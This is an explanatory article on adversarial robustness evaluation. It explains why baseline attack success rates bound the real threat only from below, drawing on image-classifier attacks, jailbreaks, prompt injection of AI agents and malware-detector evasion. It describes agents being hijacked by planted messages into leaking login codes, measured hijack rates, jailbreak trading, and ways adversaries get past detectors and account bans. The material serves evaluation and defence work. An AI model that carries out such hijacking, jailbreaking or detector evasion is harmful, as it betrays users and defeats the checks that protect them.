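# Baseline attacks as lower bounds on adversarial threat in robustness evaluation

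## What a baseline attack measures and what "conservative" means

Robustness evaluation tests how well a machine-learning system withstands people who try to make it fail. The tester runs one or more attacks on the system and counts how often they work. Many testers use published attacks, since the code exists and the results are easy to compare with earlier ones. They often treat the resulting success rate as a lower bound on the threat, assuming that a motivated adversary with more time and skill would do at least this well. How far that inference can be trusted depends on what the test measured and on the claim it is used to support.

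### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately made or altered so that a model gives an output its designers want to prevent. The best-known cases come from image classification. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly and changed each pixel value by at most 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. A person cannot see the change, but GoogLeNet gave the altered photograph a different label.

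They found the change with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method. For every pixel it works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the model's error, and then moves the pixel by a fixed amount ε in the harmful direction:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, J the cost that training minimises and η the change to the image. The paper explains the effect by addition. If a model scores an image by multiplying each of n pixels by a weight of average size m, the change shifts the score by εmn. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes very little. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a change of at most 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9%.

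*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates the two main forms of the problem for language models by who is working against whom. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model produces content its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for somebody else. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe prompt injection in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 technical post. An AI agent, a model with tools such as email and file access, starts on a legitimate task, comes across a planted message in a file or on a website, and sends the user's login code to a stranger.

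### Why testers attack instead of sampling

To measure ordinary accuracy, a tester draws a few hundred or a few thousand inputs and takes the average. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that this does not work for the worst case, which is a maximum over all permitted inputs. They imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who runs a million random trials sees at least one failure with probability

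$$1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^{10^6} \approx 0.0009995,$$

or just under 0.1%. Of every thousand testers who did this, about 999 would come away with a spotless record and no means of telling the system from one that never fails. A 95% chance of seeing a single failure takes about three billion trials. The same arithmetic troubles much less extreme cases. *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025), a study of hardware security, examines experiments in which every attempt fails and finds that confidence in a high level of security, 99% or more, requires many more samples. With independent attempts, it takes 299 straight failures to be 95% confident that the success rate lies below 1%.

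An adversary has no reason to draw inputs at random. Someone who finds a single failing input can submit it repeatedly, with a failure rate close to 100%. Searching for failures can be much more effective than random sampling because random noise raises a model's score at some pixels and lowers it at others, so its effects cancel on average. For a linear model with weights of equal size and the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, a random pattern of changes typically shifts the score by about one twenty-eighth as much as the gradient pattern does. Training on noise did not help much either. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, two networks trained on randomly perturbed digits still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the fast gradient sign examples, against 89.4% for a network without such training.

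An attack is a search, so its result depends on the quality of the search as well as on the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that when an attack fails, the model may be robust or the search may have missed a better input.

### Threat models, baseline attacks and adaptive attacks

A search for attacks needs limits, because an adversary who could rewrite the model's parameters would always win. The threat model sets these limits by stating the adversary's goals, knowledge, access and budget. The budget covers the attempts, queries, computation, money or human time an attack may use. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of the field (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), likewise classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

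Each of these entries changes what counts as a success. The maker of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Work on images usually caps the change to any one pixel; *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on published defences, uses the customary caps of 8/255 for the photo datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. A white-box adversary has the model's parameters, while a black-box adversary can only send inputs and observe outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the adversary knows how the defence works, following the principle from cryptography that only the key should need to stay secret.

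A threat model can be precise but unrealistic. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that defence papers had mostly studied abstract games with no link to a specific security concern. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits on pixel changes match real threats poorly, but defend them because they are well defined and because a model that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one. This argument applies only to models that fail, since they also say that passing the narrow test does not imply robustness in the wider world.

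Within a threat model, a baseline attack is a published, general attack that the tester runs without redesigning it for the system under test. Examples are a file of known jailbreak prompts and the fast gradient sign method applied unchanged to a new network. Someone designs an adaptive attack after the defence is fixed, using knowledge of how the defence works. The difference is whether the attack is fitted to the target, not how many queries it makes. GCG, a widely used automated attack on language models, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps by Nasr and colleagues' count, or 256,000 queries to produce one short string of text. It is still a baseline attack if nobody has adjusted it to the defence being tested.

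CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test suite that places an agent in simulated workplaces with tools and planted messages, to test an agent built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack included in the suite hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the tasks in one simulated workplace, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases.

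### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Both of CAISI's figures are attack success rates. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases on which an attack reaches its goal, as counted by a stated rule. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives the plain formula for m forbidden requests, with one run of the attack on each:

$$ASR = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} S_i$$

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

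The stated rule matters because practice varies. *Distillability of LLM Security Logic* (2025) distinguishes benchmarks that sample each prompt once, studies that sample the same instruction repeatedly, and studies that try many prompts per question and keep the best. An attack success rate of 40% can mean that a single attempt works two times in five, or that two questions in five have at least one prompt that succeeds. The judge (the rule, classifier or person that decides whether an output counts) also makes errors, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows that these can reverse the ranking of two attacks.

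Research on image classifiers more often reports robust accuracy, the share of inputs a classifier still labels correctly under attack. Given the classifier's accuracy on clean images, either measure can be calculated from the other. If a classifier labels 90% of clean images correctly and 54% under attack, the attack has succeeded on 36 of every 90 images the classifier originally got right, an ASR of 40%. Strictly, robust accuracy counts an image only if the classifier labels it correctly under every permitted change. *Stop Walking in Circles!* (2025), a paper on reducing the computation a standard image attack needs, explains that checking every change is generally computationally intractable. Researchers therefore run an attack and report the remaining accuracy, which a stronger attack would reduce.

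The unknown quantity behind both measures is the worst-case ASR, the success rate of the best attack the threat model allows. The gap is the difference between this and the measured ASR. Sometimes the gap is zero. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression, a simple classifier, that told threes from sevens, and raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For this model, provably no other change within the pixel cap does more damage. Deep networks and language models have no such guarantee, so researchers have to estimate the gap from evidence or guess.

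### One number, two claims

Researchers use baseline results in two ways. In attack studies, they argue that because their methods were simple, the real threat is at least as large as the one they measured. The UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, reasoned this way in May 2024, when Cybersecurity Dive quoted its finding that language models answered harmful questions under "relatively simple attacks". Simple methods strengthen such a finding because it does not depend on rare skill, and better methods could only add to it.

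Defence papers and benchmarks argue that a system is robust because it withstands the standard attacks. Most of the twelve language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues re-examined had reported attack success rates near zero, but those rates rose under stronger attacks. Some benchmarks use the same kind of measurement but claim less for it. MLCommons, an industry consortium, applies widely known jailbreaks to a system and reports a "Resilience Gap", the drop in the share of acceptable answers under attack. The gap does not measure how much further the best attack would lower that share. MLCommons presents the score as a tool for continuous monitoring, not as a final verdict.

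Both uses can appear in one paper. Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to show that a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. They then trained a network of the same kind on such examples, attacked it by the same method, and reported that the error had fallen to 17.9%. Both error rates are lower bounds on vulnerability. A lower bound is enough to show that the original network is vulnerable, but judging how safe the new network is requires an upper bound, which the experiment does not provide.

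"Conservative" means erring on the safe side, and which side is safe depends on the claim. A baseline ASR can only understate the threat, so it is a cautious estimate when used to argue that a system is vulnerable and an optimistic one when used to argue that it is safe. Suppose a company refuses to deploy any agent that outsiders can hijack in more than 5% of cases. CAISI's baseline figure of 11% is enough to reject the agent, and the later figure of 81% would not change that decision. If the company's limit is 20%, the baseline figure appears to clear the agent, but the later figure shows that clearing it would have been a mistake.

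Null results need the most careful interpretation. The safety organisation FAR.AI built an automated toolkit that recombines the building blocks of known jailbreaks, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across different requests, against the two strongest. This is better evidence than a short list of old prompts would give, and it probably does separate those two models from the rest, but it shows only what one search found. Human attackers search differently. In a public contest that CAISI helped to analyse, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against every one. In NIST's post on the contest, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI also remarks that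 models are increasingly robust to known static attacks.

### Which quantity the bound limits

Some papers use "lower bound" to describe attack success and others use it to describe robustness. A lower bound on attack success is an upper bound on robustness. Carlini and colleagues recommend adaptive attacks as a way to obtain an upper bound on robustness, and by "lower bound" they mean a level below which robustness will not fall. Defenders claim such a level, but only a proof can guarantee it. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, measures a third quantity, the smallest change that fools the model. A successful attack gives an upper bound on this quantity, because the smallest change can be no larger than the one the attack used, but a security guarantee requires a lower bound.

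| Quantity | What a successful attack gives | What a proof of robustness gives |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case attack success rate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| True robust accuracy | Upper bound | Lower bound |
| Smallest change that fools the model | Upper bound | Lower bound |

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports both a provable accuracy, which is a lower bound on the worst-case accuracy, and an accuracy measured under attack, which is an upper bound.

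Some authors also call a success rate a lower bound for a reason unrelated to stronger attacks. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that make purchases, does so because its automatic scorer misses successes. The scorer disagreed with a panel of independent readers on 52 of 2,391 responses, and in 51 of those it recorded fewer successes than the panel, mostly in languages other than English. This is a lower bound on how often this one attack worked, and it would hold even if no better attack existed.

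## Why one working attack bounds the best attack from below

The case for reading a baseline result as a lower bound rests on a short argument. Let T be the set of attacks that the threat model allows, and ASR(a) the success rate of one attack a. The worst-case ASR is the supremum of these rates, meaning the smallest number that none of them exceeds:

$$ASR^{*}(T) = \sup_{a \in T} ASR(a)$$

It follows at once that, for any attack a in T,

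$$ASR(a) \le ASR^{*}(T).$$

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that any adversary provides a valid lower bound on the true risk, so the attack can be weak and nobody has to understand why it works. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, apply the argument to language models, noting that the worst behaviour a tester finds by trying inputs is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. Testers cannot try every input, because there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) than particles in the known universe.

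The same inequality has two other forms, one that counts inputs and one that measures distances.

### Counting vulnerable inputs

Call an input x with correct label y vulnerable if at least one permitted change makes the model f give a wrong label. The set of vulnerable inputs is then

$$V = \{(x,y) : f(x') \neq y \text{ for some } x' \in N_\epsilon(x)\},$$

where N<sub>ε</sub>(x) contains every version of x that differs from it by no more than ε. Each success of an attack that stays within this limit is itself a change of the kind the definition asks for. The inputs the attack breaks are therefore a subset of V, and their share of the test set cannot exceed the share that is vulnerable.

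Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes, because an undiscovered attack may still succeed on some of the images that survived. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) likewise notes that a failed attack on a single input does not settle whether that input is vulnerable. Running more attacks can reveal more vulnerable inputs, but failed attacks show that an input is safe only if they amount to an exhaustive search.

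The share of vulnerable inputs equals the success rate of the best attack when the adversary can choose a different change for each input, but it can be higher when the adversary must use the same change for all of them. Suppose one string makes a chatbot answer one forbidden request, another string makes it answer a second, and no string works for both. Then 100% of the requests are vulnerable, but the best single string has an attack success rate (ASR) of 50%.

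### Measuring the smallest change

Some evaluations put no cap on the change and ask how small a harmful change can be. For an input x, write

$$d^{*}(x) = \min \{ D(x,x') : f(x') \neq y \},$$

where D measures the distance between two inputs. If an attack finds some x' that fools the model, then d*(x) is at most D(x, x').

Carlini and colleagues give the average or median of d* over many inputs as a common definition of robustness. If an attack succeeds on every input, the average distance it achieves is an upper bound on the true average. If the tester leaves out the inputs where the attack failed, the average covers only the easier ones and can fall below the true value. An attack with no limit on distance should never fail, because at worst it can replace the input with a genuine example of another class.

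Some attacks bound robustness without querying the model. One replaces an image with the most similar image that has a different label. Carlini and colleagues note that on MNIST the median distance between the two is less than 9, where distance means the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. A paper that claims a median robustness above 9 must therefore contain a mistake. Another attack turns every image plain grey, which is possible when the adversary may change every pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. No classifier can then do better than guessing.

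Distances also give a lower bound on the number of vulnerable inputs at every cap. Suppose an attack fools a classifier on four images with changes of size 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. At a cap of 0.03 at least half of the images are vulnerable, and at a cap of 0.05 at least three quarters are.

### Combining several attacks

A tester who has run several attacks can do better than report the most successful one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, advise taking the best attack for each image first and averaging afterwards. With S<sub>a</sub>(x) equal to 1 if attack a breaks input x and 0 otherwise, and n inputs in all,

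$$\max_{a}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} S_a(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \max_{a} S_a(x) \;\le\; \frac{|V|}{n}.$$

The left side is the success rate of the best single attack. The middle is the share of inputs that at least one attack breaks, which is the tighter lower bound on the share of vulnerable inputs.

If attack A breaks 30 of 100 inputs and attack B breaks 25, with 10 in common, together they break 30 + 25 − 10 = 45 inputs. The lower bound is then 45%, rather than the 30% from A alone. With the same two success rates, the combined figure could be as low as 30%, if A breaks every input that B breaks, or as high as 55%, if they have no successes in common. The tester therefore needs a record of which inputs each attack broke, and Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting results in this form.

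AutoAttack, a standard test for image classifiers, works on this principle. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. One of the four searches at random without using the model's gradients. Combining attacks protects the tester if one of them fails. On one defended classifier, one attack in the set left accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on clean images, while another cut it to 32.34%.

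When several of the attacks work well, combining them adds little. On a well-known robust classifier, the best single attack reduced accuracy to 44.28%, and all four together reduced it to 44.04%. Strong attacks on image classifiers mostly succeed on the same images. They may have found nearly all the vulnerable images, or they may share a weakness that makes them miss the same ones. We can't tell which from the overlap alone.

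Gains for language models can be much larger. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested jailbreaks that come in many variants, such as different templates or encodings. Across two attack families and three open-source models, the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeded was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the best single variant's success rate. In one case, the best of 36 variants succeeded on 81% of the requests, and for every request, at least one of the 36 succeeded.

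In the example with A and B, an adversary reaches the combined figure of 45% only if the threat model lets the adversary try both attacks on the same input. An adversary who has one try and cannot tell in advance which attack will work does best to use A every time, and succeeds in 30% of cases. A white-box adversary can avoid this limit by running both attacks on a private copy of the model and submitting only what worked. An outsider without a copy cannot do this, so if the service blocks an account after one failed attempt, 45% is not a lower bound on what the outsider can achieve.

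Published comparisons overlook this. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study that credits a method called Generation Exploitation with an ASR of 89%, against 31% for GCG. The first method draws 392 responses to each request, under 49 different settings of the model, and keeps the one that a scoring program rates highest. For GCG the study drew a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer each time, the chance of at least one in 392 independent draws is

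$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98.$$

The 89% figure can serve as a lower bound for an adversary who can query the model 392 times and control its settings, but not for one who queries it only once.

### What follows from the bound

A single genuine success proves that a vulnerability exists, whatever the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that seeks only this "existence proof" from their criticism, because it does not require a valid measurement of how often the attack works. Athalye and colleagues describe the resulting imbalance, in which an attacker needs only one way past a defence but a defender has to show that there is none. If the test also measures the success rate properly, it supports the claim that the vulnerability is at least as extensive as that rate indicates.

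The bound also carries over to stronger adversaries. If every attack in T is also in a larger set T′, then

$$ASR^{*}(T) \le ASR^{*}(T'),$$

because a supremum over more attacks cannot be smaller. A bigger budget, a looser cap on changes or fuller access to the model can never lower the worst case. Measured success rates do not always obey this rule, and Athalye and colleagues treat a violation as a sign that the attack is working badly. One of their cases is thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Its inventors combined it with training on adversarial examples and reported 80% accuracy against a white-box attack. Yet images prepared on a different model, with no access to the defended one, brought accuracy down to 67%. Anyone with full access could have used those images too, so robust accuracy against a white-box adversary was at most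 67%, whatever the white-box attack had found.

ASR(a) bounds the worst case only from below, and it is not an estimate of the worst case. Ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate of the error on new inputs. It is roughly as likely to be a little too high as a little too low, and a larger test set brings it closer. Uesato and colleagues stress that error under a chosen attack is instead biased downwards from the true risk. Testing 10,000 images instead of 100 measures ASR(a) more precisely but doesn't narrow the gap between ASR(a) and the worst case.

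The AutoAttack results show this bias. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and compared the robust accuracy it found with the figure each model's own paper had reported. AutoAttack's figure was lower for 48 of the 49, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight, whereas unbiased estimates would have erred in both directions. For the remaining model it was 0.03 points higher, and there the original evaluators had restarted their attack 180 times.

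AutoAttack's figures are bounds too. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) describes a program that builds a set of attacks step by step, each time adding whatever most improves the result per unit of extra computation. The resulting sets, run unchanged on 45 leading defences from the public leaderboard RobustBench, gave tighter evaluations than the best known for 29 of them.

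When the measured ASR is zero, the bound is only that the worst-case ASR is at least zero, which is true of every system. A null result can still be evidence of safety, but not because of this inequality. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the attack would have found adversarial inputs if the model had any, a question Uesato and colleagues recommend asking of any evaluation.

### Measured risk as a surrogate

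Uesato and colleagues give the distinction between measured and true risk a formal statement. Let ℓ be a loss, here 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and let f<sub>θ</sub> be the model with parameters θ. The true adversarial risk L and the risk measured with an attack a are

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{x' \in N_\epsilon(x)} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y)\right], \qquad \hat{L}(\theta, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_\theta(a(x)), y)\right],$$

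where the average runs over inputs x with their labels y. Researchers work with the second quantity as a surrogate for the first. The paper calls the difference the model's obscurity to the attack:

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, a) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, a) \ge 0$$

With this loss, obscurity is the share of inputs that some permitted change would defeat but that survived the attack.

Rearranged, the formula gives measured risk as true risk minus obscurity. A model can therefore lower its measured risk either by having fewer adversarial examples or by making them harder for this attack to find. Suppose a defence lowers the measured error from 80% to 30%. True risk may have fallen by 50 points, or it may have stayed at 90% while obscurity rose from 10 points to 60. Developers who choose designs by measured risk reward both kinds of improvement equally.

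To find out which kind they were looking at, Uesato and colleagues tested five defences, first with the type of test each one's inventors had used and then with stronger attacks, some of which needed no gradients. A stronger attack gives a larger lower bound on true risk, and the difference between the two measurements is a lower bound on the defence's obscurity to the weaker one.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy in the original type of test | Accuracy under the stronger attack | Obscurity, at least |
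|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% | 75 points |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | about 10% | about 65 points |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | about 1% | about 35 points |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% | 15 points |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | just under 47% | just over 0 |

The denoiser is a network that cleans each image before the classifier sees it, and it had won a public competition against more than 100 attacks. Its inventors tested it on adversarial images made for the classifier alone. Uesato and colleagues treated the two networks as one, followed the gradient through both, and found an adversarial version of every image they tried, which reduced accuracy to 0%. An undefended ImageNet classifier also scores 0% at the same cap on pixel changes, so the denoiser added no robustness against a white-box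 adversary. The 75 points it had appeared to add depended on the attacker not knowing about it.

Adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples, held up much better. For only 0.2% of images, the gradient-free attack succeeded where the standard one had failed. Uesato and colleagues call this evidence "far from conclusive", and their caution was justified. Two years later, AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of a network trained this way from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%. The attack in the original paper had therefore overestimated the network's robust accuracy by at least three points, a small gap compared with those for the other defenses.

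A defence can probably also improve its measured score while becoming less safe. Against the attack its inventors had designed, thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training scored 80%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues then reduced the combined defence's score to 30%. Both 30% and 47% are upper bounds on true robustness, so comparing them doesn't prove that the encoding made the defence weaker. But the combined defence is at most 30% robust, and later, more thorough tests of adversarial training alone have left it well above that.

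### Premises of the derivation

The derivation assumes that the test cases represent the inputs of interest, that the recorded successes are real, and that the attack belongs to T. If any of these assumptions fails, the measured rate can exceed the worst-case ASR that the tester set out to bound. Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model for jailbreaking with matching parts: a distribution of the adversary's goals, a criterion of success, and the conditions under which the attack takes place.

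If an attack breaks 30 of 100 test inputs, at least 30 of those inputs are vulnerable, and no statistics are needed to show it. A claim about other inputs has to allow for chance. If the 100 inputs were chosen at random, 30 successes support a lower bound of about 22% on the vulnerable share, with 95% confidence.

A larger sample does not help when the cases are of the wrong kind. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 requests that a large jailbreak study had written as violations of AI companies' usage policies. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of the requests succeeded without a jailbreak. One of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, the reviewers judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The study reported an ASR above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and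 GPT-4. That may well be a fair lower bound on how often the models can be led to answer such questions, but not on how often they break the policy.

Counting failed attacks as successes has a similar effect. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the attacks truly succeed, but a judge that is right 80% of the time reports an average ASR of 60%. The reported figure is then higher than the quantity it should bound from below.

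The threat model determines which attacks belong to T. If a defence claims to withstand changes up to a distance of 1.5, Carlini and colleagues do not count an attack that uses larger changes as a break, even if the finding is useful in other ways. The threat model also specifies the adversary's access to the model. A white-box adversary can run a black-box attack too, so that attack's success rate is a lower bound for both kinds of adversary, but an attack that reads the model's parameters gives no bound for adversaries who can only send queries.

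## Whether a real adversary could and would run the attack

A baseline attack's success rate is a lower bound on that of the best attack the threat model allows, but the tester writes the threat model. Real attackers' access, skills and aims may differ from what the tester assumed. To claim that a motivated adversary would succeed at least as often as the baseline, testers need an argument about real attackers as well as about the model.

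### The dominance argument

Gilmer and colleagues state the core of the argument in passing: "a more powerful adversary can always mimic a weaker one". Because the attack is public, an adversary can copy it and expect roughly the success rate that the tester measured. An adversary with more time or skill can then try to improve it, keeping only the changes that help. In game theory terms, this strategy dominates running the baseline alone, meaning that it never does worse.

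The baseline result is a lower bound for a particular adversary only if that adversary can carry out the baseline attack on the deployed system. The adversary must have the access the attack requires, be able to make the necessary changes, and finish before the system's operators step in. Even then, the bound applies to what the adversary could achieve, and one with other priorities may choose a different attack or none at all.

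The easiest assumption to defend is that adversaries can get hold of published attacks. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* reports that Open Measures, which tracks online threats, found people discovering jailbreaks on 4chan, developing them together on Discord and selling them on Telegram. An adversary therefore does not have to read research papers to find one.

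The claim that adversaries would go on to improve the attack relies on Kerckhoffs' principle, the 1883 rule of cryptography that only the key should need to stay secret. Carlini and colleagues apply it even to adversaries who can only send queries. A defender may keep some values secret if they are easy to replace and nobody can work them out by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for each input meets this standard, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an adversary can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

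Kerckhoffs' principle is to assume that the adversary knows the design of the defence, but not necessarily the model's parameters. An adversary can run a baseline attack even without knowing the design, because the attack makes no use of how the defence works. If a defence stayed secret, adversaries might be unable to beat the baseline, but they could still match it.

Carlini and colleagues' claim that failure under small changes "almost certainly" implies failure under realistic threats is a dominance argument too. Someone who may repaint a whole picture may also change each pixel slightly, so the realistic set of attacks contains the narrow one. The realistic worst case can be much worse. Gilmer and colleagues reduced a defended handwritten-digit classifier's accuracy to 0% by altering only the background, though nobody had broken it within its limit on per-pixel changes. They also tried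 drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which needed no knowledge of the model and took a median of six queries to find an error.

The word "almost" matters in fields where the realistic set does not contain the narrow one. Carlini and colleagues note that in malware detection an adversary may have no direct control over the features the classifier reads. In slides on attacking real systems, Carlini (2021) described malware as a setting where the attacker has almost no query access and knows neither the features nor the model, and where the usual limits on the size of a change "don't matter".

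### Access to the model

A white-box attack gives no lower bound on the threat from outsiders who can only send queries, so a tester who wants one has to use attacks that those outsiders can run. Testers sometimes deliberately use fuller access to look for an upper bound instead.

According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a real attacker cannot read the gradients of a deployed network intrusion detector, and operators do not build these systems for outsiders to query. The practical attacks are blind changes to network traffic, which need neither gradients nor queries and take almost no effort to produce.

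An adversary without gradients could plausibly search in another way. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers one who follows the same procedure as GCG but picks candidate changes at random and keeps the best. This random search still needs feedback from the detector and is probably less efficient. In the same study, trying more candidates at each step of the gradient-guided attack soon stopped helping much, because the gradient had already identified the bytes that mattered. The tester should therefore run the random search and report its success rate instead of assuming that it matches the gradient attack's.

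### Changes that no working program can have

Image attacks usually change the pixels that the model reads, and an adversary who submits an image file can do the same. Malware detectors instead turn a program into a list of features, such as the permissions it requests and the web addresses it contains, and classify the list. Many researchers attack the list directly. An attack is realisable if an adversary can build a real object that produces the altered features. This can be hard or impossible for software.

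Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, put this in mathematical form. Let z be a program and φ(z) = x its features. An attack on the features finds a change δ* such that the classifier labels x + δ* harmless. The adversary then needs a way T of modifying the program itself, and the result is generally

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta^{*} + \eta.$$

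The extra term η stands for side-effect features. Adding a function call to a program may mean importing the code that the call depends on, and the imported code brings features of its own. These do not follow the gradient, so they can help or hurt the attack. The attack must also use only transformations available to the adversary, and the modified program must keep its malicious function, look plausible to a human analyst, and survive automatic clean-up such as the removal of unused code.

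Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful change to the features is necessary for a real attack but not sufficient. It becomes sufficient if the adversary can also alter every feature by any permitted amount, as with the pixels of an image. For software, the relation between the measured rate and the threat is therefore looser than the usual inequality suggests:

$$ASR(a) \le ASR^{*}(\text{features}), \qquad ASR^{*}(\text{programs}) \le ASR^{*}(\text{features}).$$

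The measured success rate and the real threat have the same upper bound, but neither bounds the other. If an attack succeeds on 90% of feature lists, a real adversary might be able to build a working program for all of them or for none. *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* (2020) likewise treats a working program that evades detection as an immediate threat, unlike an evasive list of features.

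Even so, malware detectors are not safe. Pierazzi and colleagues built real attacks on DREBIN, a detector for Android apps, and on Sec-SVM, a hardened version that forces an adversary to change more features. They transplanted code from harmless apps into malicious ones and ensured that the added code never runs. Every modified app their tool produced evaded the detector, and each took a few minutes to produce on average. They also installed the modified apps on an emulator to check that they still started.

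This is good evidence that the attack is realisable, but it needs two qualifications as a lower bound. The 100% figure excludes apps on which the tool crashed. Pierazzi and colleagues blame these crashes on bugs in research software, but a bound covering all malicious apps would have to count them as failures. They also assumed that the adversary knows the detector completely, so the result does not apply to someone who lacks that knowledge.

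Other work suggests that malware can often evade detection even when its features only approximately match the intended ones. *PAD* (2023), a paper on malware detection, describes earlier experiments in which researchers translated feature changes into real files only approximately, and the files still evaded anti-malware scanners. In the paper's own preliminary tests on Android apps, side-effect features did not noticeably weaken the attacks.

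Full attacks on real objects take a lot of resources to run, so *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) recommends attacking the features instead, while allowing only changes that respect known constraints on realistic data. Such substitutes vary in how well they work. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tested whether training on unrealistic examples protects models against realistic attacks in text classification, botnet detection and malware detection. In some cases the unrealistic examples protected the model as well as realistic ones did, and in others they helped only a little. A tester who reports feature-level results as a bound should therefore check at least some of them on real objects from the same field.

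### Monitoring, rate limits and bans

The operators of a deployed system may interrupt an attack that could run to completion in a laboratory. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues) and *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues) both observe that researchers mostly study models in isolation. In practice, a model is one part of a larger system.

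*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), a position paper by university and industry researchers, describes Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that need many queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The final decision draws on several layers and takes time, so a spammer gets little feedback from each attempt. An attack that needs thousands of quick answers could defeat the last layer offline and still be outside R.

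Bans can have the same effect. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media site might close an account the first time someone tries to upload a prohibited image, leaving the adversary with very few queries. This helps less if the adversary can easily open another account. LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site relaying a *Financial Times* story, reports that criminals sell access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, and that some sellers promise a free replacement if the first account is blocked.

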